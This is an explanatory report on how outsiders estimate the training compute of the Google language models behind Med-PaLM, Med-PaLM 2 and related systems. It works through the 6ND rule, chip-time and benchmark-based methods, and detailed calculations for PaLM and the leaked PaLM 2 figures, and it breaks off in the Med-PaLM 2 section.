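# Estimated training compute of the base models behind Med-PaLM, AlphaEvolve, AlphaProof and AI co-scientist

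## Training compute and how outsiders estimate it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model. Researchers use it as a measure of a model's scale and, more loosely, of its abilities, and some lawmakers have written compute thresholds into rules. Google has used large language models in four specialised systems: Med-PaLM for medicine, AlphaProof for mathematics, AlphaEvolve for mathematics and computing, and AI co-scientist for laboratory research. Whether a limit on training compute would have forbidden the models under these systems depends on how much was used to train them. Google published the size and training data of PaLM, the oldest of these models, but much less about the later ones, so the answer depends mostly on outsiders' estimates.

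A limit on training compute can be a cap, which forbids training above a stated amount, or a reporting threshold, which allows the training but imposes duties on the developer. Only a cap could have stopped Google from building any of the systems in this report. The European Union's AI Act sets a reporting threshold at 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

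### The four systems and their base models

A base model is the general language model that a specialised system is built on. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model for a particular purpose, usually with far less computation than the original training.

**Med-PaLM** answers medical questions in ordinary prose. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues built it from Flan-PaLM, a version of the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM that Google had already fine-tuned to follow instructions (*Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, 2023).

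**AlphaProof** proves mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its prover is a separate, fairly small network. Google's much larger Gemini model translated problems from ordinary language into Lean for the prover to train on.

**AlphaEvolve** uses language models to improve computer programs. The models propose changes to the code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) names two base models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, which makes a large number of quick suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which makes occasional better ones.

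**AI co-scientist** proposes research hypotheses and plans for testing them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a group of Gemini-based agents that generate, criticise, rank and rewrite hypotheses in a tournament. When Google announced the system in February 2025, it said the system was built on Gemini 2.0.

AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist also use a great deal of compute after training, when someone gives them a problem. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single AlphaEvolve candidate program. Gottweis and colleagues tracked co-scientist across 203 research goals and found that its hypotheses kept rising in the system's own tournament ratings the longer it ran, with no sign of levelling off. This test-time compute is separate from training compute, so a limit on training would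 affect the two systems only through the Gemini models they use.

### FLOP, tokens and powers of ten

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip can perform per second. The two units are easy to confuse because many authors write "FLOPs" for either.

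The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, multiplies the amount by ten. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, one H100 would need a little over three years to perform 10^23 FLOP, about 32 years for 10^24, 317 years for 10^25 and some 3,170 years for 10^26. Ten thousand H100s at peak speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days, but the actual time would be longer because they can't sustain that speed.

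Because the limits under discussion are a factor of ten apart, it makes sense to state errors as factors too. A 30% error rarely changes which limits a model appears to exceed, but a fivefold error often does.

Most estimates also use the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one, that the model processes during training.

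### Counting the operations: the 6ND rule

Anyone who knows a model's parameter count, N, and the number of tokens it was trained on, D, can estimate its training compute as C ≈ 6 × N × D. The 6 is the approximate number of floating-point operations per parameter needed to train on one token.

The first part is the forward pass, in which the model processes the token and predicts the next one. The network represents the token as a list of numbers. A layer that takes in n numbers and outputs m has n × m parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. For each parameter, the computer multiplies the input by the parameter and adds the product to the output's running total, which takes 2 FLOP. The forward pass therefore takes 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

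The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction would have been better. This takes two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to run the same calculations on the layer before it. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, which is used to update them. Across all layers, each calculation takes about as many multiplications and additions as the forward pass, or 2N per token, so the backward pass takes about 4N. The forward and backward passes together take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

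Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an early statement of the rule, and the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, has the same count: 2 FLOP per parameter per token, times three for the backward pass. For a worked case, the DatologyAI Team's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) reports a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens:

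6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The same paper gives 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP for a rival model with only 1.2 billion parameters. That is ten times the compute of the larger model, because the developer trained the smaller one on 28 trillion tokens. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a model's training compute from its parameter count alone.

The rule omits some work, mainly part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones in its context and takes more compute as the text gets longer. Under the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of omitted to counted work is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). For a model of width 1,600 reading 1,024 tokens at a time, that is 1,024 ÷ 19,200, or about 5%. The ratio is lower for wider models and higher for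 longer texts. Erben and colleagues checked the rule on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model for which Meta, its developer, published the necessary details. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a fuller calculation, which allows for a late phase of training on very long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25. The gap of about 6% is negligible compared with limits that are a factor of ten apart.

The larger mistakes come from putting the wrong N or D into the formula.

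A developer may train a model on the same text several times, and each pass takes as much compute as the first. D therefore has to count every token processed, including repeats, so a collection of 1 trillion tokens used four times enters the formula as 4 trillion. When data is repeated, an estimate based only on the size of the collection will be too low.

Mixture-of-experts models cause errors in the other direction. These models contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. N should therefore count only the active parameters, since the rest do no arithmetic for that token. Trinity Large, another model in the DatologyAI paper, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion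 parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, which is 31 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the 10^25 line. If a developer does not disclose whether a model is a mixture of experts, or how many parameters are active, an estimate based on a leaked parameter count could be wrong by that much.

Some other designs change the multiplier. In an encoder-decoder model, one half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output. Only half of the parameters work on each token, so the GPT-3 paper halves its count. Frozen parameters, which take part in training without changing, each take 4 FLOP per token according to Erben and colleagues, because training skips the calculation that would update them.

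Reinforcement learning requires a separate calculation because the model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N per token for the forward pass that writes the answers, 2N for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and 6N for the training step. The total is 10N per token written if the model trains once on each answer.

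Ordinary fine-tuning adds almost nothing to a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues work through the example of Tülu 405B, a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 3.1 405B. One stage of its fine-tuning, on 150 million tokens, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. Large-scale reinforcement learning, however, can make up a significant share of the total for recent models.

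### Counting chip time

An outsider who does not know N and D may still know something about the machines. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish.

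Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models and their training compute, illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI. OpenAI stated that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, that is, the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day or of any other combination with the same product. A V100 can reach 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

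2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Two of those inputs, the utilisation and the number format, are guesses. OpenAI did not state the utilisation. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large training runs at 30 to 50%, and at 50% the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20 to 60%, which puts the result between 5.4 × 10^21 and 1.6 × 10^22, a threefold difference. The number format matters because chips run faster on numbers with fewer digits. Epoch AI inferred the 16-bit format from the year and the size of the company. For MedBERT, a medical language model, it estimated that not knowing the format could change the answer by a factor of four.

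The two methods agree well when the details are public. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each and an assumed utilisation of 40%, that cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so it would take 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP estimated with the 6ND rule. Big training runs usually last two to four months, so the two methods are at least consistent here. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some of the inputs were guesses.

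The more reliable method depends on who is making the estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because an outsider using the hardware method normally has to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, because a regulator can ask for the machine logs, which a developer will share more readily than the design of its model.

### Reading compute off test scores

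For several of the Gemini models, outsiders have neither the parameter and token counts nor a record of chip time, but they do have the benchmark scores that developers publish. Benchmarks are standard tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Models with more training compute tend to score higher on them, so a method called benchmark imputation estimates a model's training compute from its scores.

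Epoch AI collects the benchmark scores of models whose training compute is known and fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark. The curve is S-shaped because weak models all score near the level of guessing and strong ones all score near full marks. To estimate the compute of a model for which it is unknown, Epoch AI finds the amount of compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve, then takes the median of these estimates.

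Estimating compute from a benchmark score is less reliable than predicting a score from compute, because where the S-curve flattens out, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. If the curve has the common logistic form and scores run from 0 to 100%, moving from 90 to 95% shifts the compute estimate by almost twice as many orders of magnitude as moving from 50 to 60%. The method therefore works poorly for a leading model that scores near the maximum on a test. Taking the median over many benchmarks helps somewhat.

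A curve fitted to old models will overestimate the compute of a new one, because developers keep finding ways to get the same score from less compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024.

Epoch AI checked the method's accuracy with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model of known compute from the data, fitted the curves without it, estimated the model's compute from its scores, and compared the estimate with the known figure. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

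| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
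| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0, which is respectable for a method that uses only test scores. But that average seems to rest on just the seven comparisons in the table, because their errors also average 2.2. Five of the seven estimates were too high and two were too low. An error of a factor of two matters near a limit such as 10^25 FLOP. Five of the rows are for models that took less compute than that, and the method put two of those five above the limit.

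The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, whose estimate was 4.6 times too high. The method cannot distinguish a model that is unusually good for its compute from an ordinary model trained with more compute. It will therefore overestimate compute for any developer that trains more efficiently than the makers of the reference models, which may well include Google.

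Outsiders seem to have overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). His remark covers outside estimates in general, and Kaplan's ceiling applies only to "most" of the year's models, so neither shows how far off any single estimate was. Still, they are a reason to treat imputed figures for other secretive developers as more likely too high than too low.

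Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Part of their score comes from computation done while answering, and a curve fitted to ordinary models would attribute all of it to training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of o1's strongest version took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Pretraining is the initial training on huge amounts of text. The reasoning training improved ability far more than the same number of FLOP would have in pretraining, so the old curves would overestimate o1's training compute many times over.

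### Margins of error and what a total includes

Epoch AI grades each entry in its database, and each grade stands for a 90% interval around the recorded value. "Confident" means within a factor of about 3 either way, "Likely" within 10, and "Speculative" within about 31. An entry is graded "Confident" if the developer reported the figures, or if the only guess is an ordinary one such as the utilisation. Estimates that depend almost wholly on plausible ranges for training time and hardware are graded "Speculative".

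Suppose the database lists a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is graded Confident, the interval runs from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25, and the model almost certainly lies between the 10^25 and 10^26 limits. If it is graded Likely, the interval runs from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, and the model could be above or below either limit. If it is graded Speculative, the interval runs from just under 10^24 to more than 9 × 10^26, and the only limit the model clearly exceeds is 10^23.

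The grades are a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses the labels "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative". GPT-4 is low-precision on that list, although the database's documentation uses it as the example of a Speculative estimate.

Epoch AI's total for a model includes the training of any pretrained model that went into it, and its database records fine-tuning in a separate column. Med-PaLM's total therefore includes all of PaLM's training compute, so Med-PaLM does not count as a small model even though its medical training took little compute. Laws and proposed caps may count compute differently. When a system uses two base models, as AlphaEvolve does, the sum of their training compute is at most twice the larger figure. That difference is well within the margin of error for the Gemini models, so it matters little whether one uses the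 sum or the larger figure.

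## Med-PaLM: PaLM, whose size and data were published

Med-PaLM is the easiest of the four systems to estimate because Google published both inputs to the 6ND rule. Its base model, PaLM, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The later training that turned PaLM into Med-PaLM added about 0.2%.

### From PaLM to Med-PaLM

Google introduced PaLM (Pathways Language Model) in April 2022. It came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of webpages, books, Wikipedia, news, source code and social media conversations. Singhal and colleagues tested all three on medical questions after tuning them to follow instructions. The largest beat the middle one by more than 14% and the smallest by more than 24%, so they built Med-PaLM on the largest. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, is based on PaLM 2, according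 to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), so its compute needs a separate estimate.

A model like PaLM has only learned to continue text, so it sometimes repeats an instruction instead of following it. Google therefore fine-tuned PaLM on more than 1,800 language tasks phrased as instructions, some with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, and called the result Flan-PaLM. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that this fine-tuning took 0.2% of PaLM's pretraining compute, which is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and equivalent to training on another 1.6 billion tokens.

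Singhal and colleagues turned Flan-PaLM into Med-PaLM by training only a "soft prompt", leaving all of the model's parameters unchanged. PaLM converts each token of an ordinary text prompt into a list of 18,432 numbers. A soft prompt consists of such lists with no text behind them. The team put 100 of these lists in front of every medical question, started them at random values, and trained them to make the model more likely to produce the answers that clinicians had written. The soft prompt therefore has 100 × 18,432, or about 1.84 million, trainable numbers, roughly one for every 293,000 parameters in the model.

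The training set was also tiny, at 65 examples. Five clinicians wrote example answers to a sample of patients' questions, then discarded the ones they thought would teach the model badly. The team chose this method over fine-tuning the whole model because of the cost of computing and clinicians' work.

The effect on the answers was still large. Clinicians judged that 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's long answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.6% of Med-PaLM's and 92.9% of other clinicians'. The share of answers that could lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.9%. The share with inappropriate or incorrect content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, perhaps because Med-PaLM's answers were longer. These figures come from 140 questions, with one clinician rating each answer, so the small differences may not be meaningful.

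### Counting PaLM's operations

With the published figures, the 6ND rule gives:

6 × (5.4 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^11) = 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP

PaLM is a dense model, not a mixture of experts, so N is all 540 billion parameters. Singhal and colleagues report that Google made exactly one pass through the training data, so D is 780 billion tokens.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) list the same 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, about eight times their figure for GPT-3. They almost certainly put the same published numbers into the same formula, because their figures for the two smaller PaLM models also equal 6ND to the last digit. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be, although most of them worked at Google or its sister laboratory DeepMind and were well placed to notice a wrong number.

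The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, and for PaLM it is possible to work out how much. A Google Cloud post reprinted by AIPressRoom gives the missing work per token as 12 × L × H × Q × T. Here L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer (units that each relate the tokens to one another in their own way), Q the size of a head and T the length of the text. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, give PaLM 118 layers and 48 heads of size 256, and Google trained it on sequences of 2,048 tokens:

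12 × 118 × 48 × 256 × 2,048 = 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token

The parameters account for 6 × (5.4 × 10^11), or 3.24 × 10^12, FLOP per token. Attention adds about 1.1%, which brings the total training compute to 2.55 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Checking the count against chip time

Google trained PaLM on TPU v4 chips, the fourth generation of its own AI processor. An indirect figure for the chip time comes from Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*. They took a partly trained PaLM, gave it a short extra stage of a different kind of training, and called the result U-PaLM. It matched the finished PaLM at around half the compute, a saving that they put at 4.4 million TPU v4 hours. The whole of PaLM's training would then have taken about 8.8 million. A TPU v4 has a peak speed of 275 × 10^12 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format used for this kind of work, according to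 Pope and colleagues. With the usual guess of 30 to 50% utilisation, the hardware method gives:

- at 30%: (8.8 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (2.75 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- at 50%: (8.8 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (2.75 × 10^14) × 0.5 = 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The direct count falls just below the bottom of this range, but "half" is approximate. Tay and colleagues also compare about 1,075 zettaFLOP (1 zettaFLOP is 10^21 FLOP) for U-PaLM with 2,500 for PaLM. That is a saving of 57%, which would imply a total of only 7.7 million hours.

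Lennart Heim, who estimates the training compute of AI models, citing the PaLM paper, reports that Google used 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours. That is 8.4 million chip-hours, in which the chips could have performed 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed. The direct count is about 30% of that, which is the average utilisation over the whole period.

Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* gives PaLM's utilisation as 46%. Over 8.4 million hours, that would mean 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one and a half times the direct count.

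The training speed explains most of the gap. *PaLM* (2023), a blog summary of Google's paper, gives a speed of 238,300 tokens per second. At that speed, all 6,144 chips would have finished 780 billion tokens in 909 hours, or 5.6 million chip-hours, but Google used 8.4 million. The 46% applies to normal running, whereas the chip-hours include "some downtime and repeated steps", in words Heim quotes. About a third of the chip time must have gone on downtime, repeated steps or slower stretches of training.

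The speed can also be used to check the other published figures. At 3.28 × 10^12 FLOP per token, attention included, 238,300 tokens per second comes to 7.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The 6,144 chips have a combined peak of 1.69 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the utilisation is 46.2%, the same figure as in the *PaLM* summary. Google presumably calculated its figure in much the same way, so the match shows that the parameter count, speed and peak are consistent, but it isn't an independent measurement of utilisation.

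*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's post announcing the model, gives a utilisation of 57.8%, which could lead an outsider to a less accurate estimate. This figure includes recomputation. To save memory, the chips discard some of the forward pass's intermediate results and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. The 46% figure and the 6ND rule both exclude this repeated work. The ratio of the two utilisation figures is 1.25, so the chips did about a quarter more arithmetic than the rule includes.

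*TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on the chip, reports that PaLM sustained 57.8% of peak hardware performance over 50 days. That can hardly be an average for useful work, because at the corresponding speed 6,144 chips would have processed 1.03 trillion tokens in 50 days, well over the 780 billion PaLM was trained on.

The direct count is the better estimate because the hardware method needs the average utilisation over all the hours, and the only way to get the 30% above was to work backwards from the direct count. Chip time is still useful for catching gross errors. If Google had processed 3 trillion tokens, for instance, the chips would have had to run faster than their peak speed.

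### What the later training added

Nobody has published a FLOP figure for Med-PaLM's soft prompt, but the training settings put a ceiling on it. Singhal and colleagues trained for 200 steps with 32 examples in each, so the model processed 6,400 examples, or each of the 65 about 98 times. Suppose that every example filled PaLM's 2,048-token sequence length, which is surely too generous. Frozen parameters take 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, so the cost was at most:

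6,400 × 2,048 × 4 × (5.4 × 10^11) = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 0.001% of PaLM's pretraining. The chips that trained PaLM could have processed this many tokens in under a minute. The team tried three learning rates and two settings for weight decay, which discourages large values. If it ran all six combinations, the total was at most 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still less than 0.01% of pretraining.

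| Step | What training changed | Training data | Compute (FLOP) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | all 540 billion parameters | 780 billion tokens | 2.53 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Flan-PaLM | all 540 billion parameters | more than 1,800 tasks | about 5 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
| Med-PaLM | 1.84 million new numbers | 65 examples | at most 2.8 × 10^19 per run | 0.001% |

U-PaLM, which is not an ancestor of Med-PaLM, shows roughly how much compute a short round of further training takes for a model this size. Tay and colleagues trained the 540-billion-parameter version for 20,000 steps on about 1.3 billion tokens, and put the extra compute at 0.16%. By the 6ND rule that is 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the compute used to fine-tune Flan-PaLM.

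The same run shows that estimating fine-tuning compute from chip time can give a figure that is much too high. The run used 512 chips for about five days, or 61,000 chip-hours. That is 0.7% of PaLM's chip time, but the run performed only 0.16% as much compute. Its utilisation works out at about 7%, so assuming the usual 30 to 50% would give an estimate four to seven times too high. Small batches are a likely reason. Pope and colleagues found that they lower utilisation when a trained model is generating text, and they may have had a similar effect here.

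U-PaLM's results also suggest that Google could have trained a model as good as PaLM with less compute. U-PaLM matched the finished PaLM on average over 26 language tests, using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than half of PaLM's training compute. The tests were general rather than medical, and the team had enough compute for only three such comparisons at the largest size, so it's unclear whether Med-PaLM's answers would have been as good with U-PaLM as the base.

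PaLM was also very large for the amount of text it was trained on, according to the *PaLM* summary. It was trained on about 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from the same period. Later developers mostly moved toward Chinchilla's ratio. So Google probably used more compute than it needed to for Med-PaLM's base model, which took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

### How far off the estimate could be

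If Google rounded both published figures to the nearest 10 billion, the true parameter count could differ by up to 0.9% and the token count by up to 0.6%. Attention adds 1.1% and the later training 0.2%. Even if all of these differences were in the same direction, the total would be within about 3% of 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP. By comparison, Epoch AI's best grade, "Confident", allows for an error of up to a factor of three. The estimates for the other base models are all much less certain than this one.

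The total depends more on what is counted than on any of these errors. Including recomputation raises it to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Google also had to repeat an unknown number of steps, which would add more. But even if all 8.4 million chip-hours had run at the full 57.8% utilization with no downtime, the chips would have performed only 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the two smaller PaLM models as part of the same project would add 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 13% of the direct count. On any of these definitions, Med-PaLM took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

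## Med-PaLM 2: PaLM 2, known from a press leak

Google probably used about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model of Med-PaLM 2, almost three times as much as for PaLM. This estimate uses the same 6ND rule, but both inputs, the parameter count and the number of training tokens, come from internal documents that a news organisation saw in 2023. Google has not confirmed either number, and the published evidence is only a weak check on them.

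### Which model, and how Google adapted it

The base model was PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023. *Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023) listed four sizes, named Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn from smallest to largest, but gave no parameter counts. The 2023 preprint on Med-PaLM 2, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, and the version published in *Nature Medicine*, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), both call the base model "PaLM 2". Neither names a size when describing the model.

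The largest PaLM 2 is a reasonable guess for the base model, because the same group had built Med-PaLM on the largest PaLM, and because Med-PaLM 2's best score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, was level with that of GPT-4's base version (86.5% and 86.1%). If the team used a smaller PaLM 2, the estimate here is too high for Med-PaLM 2. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023, eight weeks before it released PaLM 2, so the team may also have started from an earlier version than the public one.

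The team fine-tuned the model itself, following the recipe that had produced Flan-PaLM, whereas for Med-PaLM it had trained only a soft prompt. Of the 193,064 training examples, 64 were patients' questions with long answers, and the rest were multiple-choice exam questions. The 64 patients' questions made up a quarter of the training mix, so the model saw each of them far more often than any exam question.

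The paper's methods section does not give the number of training steps, but a generous guess is enough to show that the fine-tuning hardly matters. The largest dataset, MedMCQA, has 182,822 examples and made up 37.5% of the mix. Going through it once would therefore mean training on about 488,000 examples in total. If each one filled 2,048 tokens, which is far too long for an exam question, the model would have processed about a billion tokens:

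6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (1.0 × 10^9) = 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 0.03% of the estimate for PaLM 2. In a run of that length, the model would also have seen each of the 64 long-answer examples about 1,900 times, so the real run was probably shorter. The team trained at least one other version, on MedQA alone. The 86.5% score comes from that version, while the main model scored 85.4%.

Part of the improvement over Med-PaLM came from test-time compute. In a method called ensemble refinement, the model writes 11 answers to a question, then uses them to write 33 revised answers, and the most common revised answer becomes the final one. This raised the main model's MedQA score to 85.4%, from 79.7% with an ordinary prompt. Even with the ordinary prompt, Med-PaLM 2 beat Flan-PaLM's best result of 67.6% by 12 points, so most of the gain came from the new base model and its fine-tuning.

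### The leaked figures

Google's technical report on PaLM 2 gives neither the parameter count nor the token count. It describes the largest PaLM 2 as "significantly smaller" than the largest PaLM, but trained with more compute and on a significantly larger body of text. On its web page *PaLM 2*, Google also says that the model is smaller than PaLM and that this makes it faster and cheaper to run.

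The missing numbers appeared in the press within days of the release. CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) gives 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, both from internal Google documents. A Google spokesperson declined to comment. With these figures, the 6ND rule gives:

6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (3.6 × 10^12) = 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 2.9 times PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24. Rounding in the two leaked figures could change the result by about 3%, but whether the figures are correct is a much larger uncertainty.

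The leaked figures fit what Google said. A model with 340 billion parameters is 37% smaller than PaLM, and 3.6 trillion tokens is 4.6 times PaLM's 780 billion. But Google said only "smaller" and "more", and a wide range of figures would satisfy that description equally well. A model with 200 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens would fit, and would have taken 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. So would one with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which would have taken 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or eight times as much. Google had also made its statements before CNBC published the leak, so anyone inventing figures could have chosen a pair that matched.

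CNBC's earlier reporting is better evidence. Before the release, CNBC reported that Google had trained PaLM 2 on 100 languages, and Google's announcement confirmed this. That suggests its source had access to the project, although it doesn't show that CNBC read every number in the documents correctly.

Google published the chip time used to train PaLM, which can be compared with the FLOP count, but it published nothing similar for PaLM 2. Outsiders can therefore only check whether the leaked figures were feasible. On the 6,144 TPU v4 chips that trained PaLM, at PaLM's utilisation of 46%, 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 109 days. That is an ordinary length for a large training run, and it fits within the 13 months between the two models' announcements. But a run twice the size would also have been feasible, so this check rules out very little.

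### Twenty tokens per parameter

Google described PaLM 2 as an example of "compute-optimal scaling", which suggests another test. The idea comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who asked in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and looked for the size that gave the lowest loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) at each budget. As the budget grew, the best model size and number of tokens grew at about the same rate, so the ratio stayed roughly constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

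They then tested the prediction at a larger scale. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

PaLM was far from this ratio, at 1.4 tokens per parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that for models of PaLM's scale, moving to Chinchilla's ratio would give the same loss for about a quarter of the compute. Google therefore had a strong reason to raise the ratio for PaLM 2, and the leaked figures show a large increase, to 10.6 tokens per parameter (3.6 trillion ÷ 340 billion).

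That is still only about half of 20. At 340 billion parameters, the rule would call for 6.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (6.8 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

If the leaked parameter count is right and Google followed the rule exactly, the estimate of 7.3 × 10^24 is too low by a factor of 1.9.

The ratio makes the mismatch look worse than it is. With a budget of 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a target of 20 tokens per parameter, Google would have trained a model with about 250 billion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens. The model described in the leak is 37% larger and was trained on 27% fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, at a fixed budget, loss plotted against model size forms a smooth valley. The slope is gentle near the bottom, so a model this far from the optimum would probably be only slightly worse.

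The figure of 20 is also uncertain, particularly for a model this large. The biggest model in the main experiments had 16 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the leaked size. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the optimum, and the third gave a model of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, or 60 tokens per parameter. They also warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. Both would raise the ratio, making the leaked figure of 10.6 harder to explain.

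Google may have found a different optimal ratio of dataset size to model size. Its web page defines compute-optimal scaling as growing the model and the dataset in proportion, but does not give the proportion. PaLM 2 also had a new architecture, a new training objective and a different mixture of text, any of which could have changed the best ratio. Token counts may not be directly comparable either, because the same meaning can take more tokens in one language than in another, and PaLM 2's text covered more than 100 languages.

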